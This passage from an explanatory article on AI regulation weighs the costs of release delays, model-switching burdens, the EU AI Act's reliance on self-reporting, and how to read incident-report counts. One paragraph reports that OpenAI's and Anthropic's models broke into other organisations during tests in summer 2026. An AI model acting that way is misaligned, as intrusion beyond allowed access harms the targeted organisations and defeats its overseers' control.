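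Delay may cost developers more than paperwork. GPT-5.6 spent 12 days in limited release before the administration reportedly approved a wider one. If a new model would bring in an extra $2 billion a year, a 12-day delay would cost up to $66 million, twice the yearly compliance budget in the previous example. The EU's rules normally cause no such delay because developers do not need approval before release.

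Model-level rules create some work for downstream developers even when they have no new legal duties. Cornelißen advises companies to make it easy to switch models in their products, in case the EU restricts the one they use. Switching may take only a new setting and some tests for a customer-service bot, but a hospital might have to repeat months of checks before it could trust a different model.

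### Whether the rules have made models safer

The clearest effect of the EU's rules so far has been to give officials information. OpenAI filed an incident report, and the Commission could demand answers when voluntarily submitted documents were not enough. The Commission has not published the compulsory answers, so it is unknown whether they are any better. The public record to early December contains no fine, recall or order to change a model under these rules.

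The AI Act's duties were already in effect when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations in the summer of 2026. The duties did not prevent these incidents, but the Commission could not yet punish violations, and the research exemption may have put the tests involved outside the law. The incidents are therefore better evidence of a gap in the rules than of how well the rules work where they clearly apply.

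The effect of requiring safety frameworks is also hard to identify, because leading developers had published them before California made them compulsory. The law may have stopped developers from quietly abandoning their promises, but nobody can observe what they would have done without it. A better test would be to check whether the promises in each company's framework became more specific or vaguer after the law took effect.

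Another weakness is that the EU's most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, as The Future Society and other groups pointed out in an open letter that Uuk describes. The groups want officials to be able to check claims about training compute and test results. Without such checks, a developer can underreport its compute to avoid the stricter duties and skip tests that an honest competitor pays for.

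An increase in incident reports would be hard to interpret. If developers reported five incidents one year and fifteen the next, their models might have become more dangerous, or the developers might have become better at noticing and reporting problems. To tell the difference, regulators would need to know how many tests each developer had run, how closely it had watched them, and how many incidents outsiders had discovered first.
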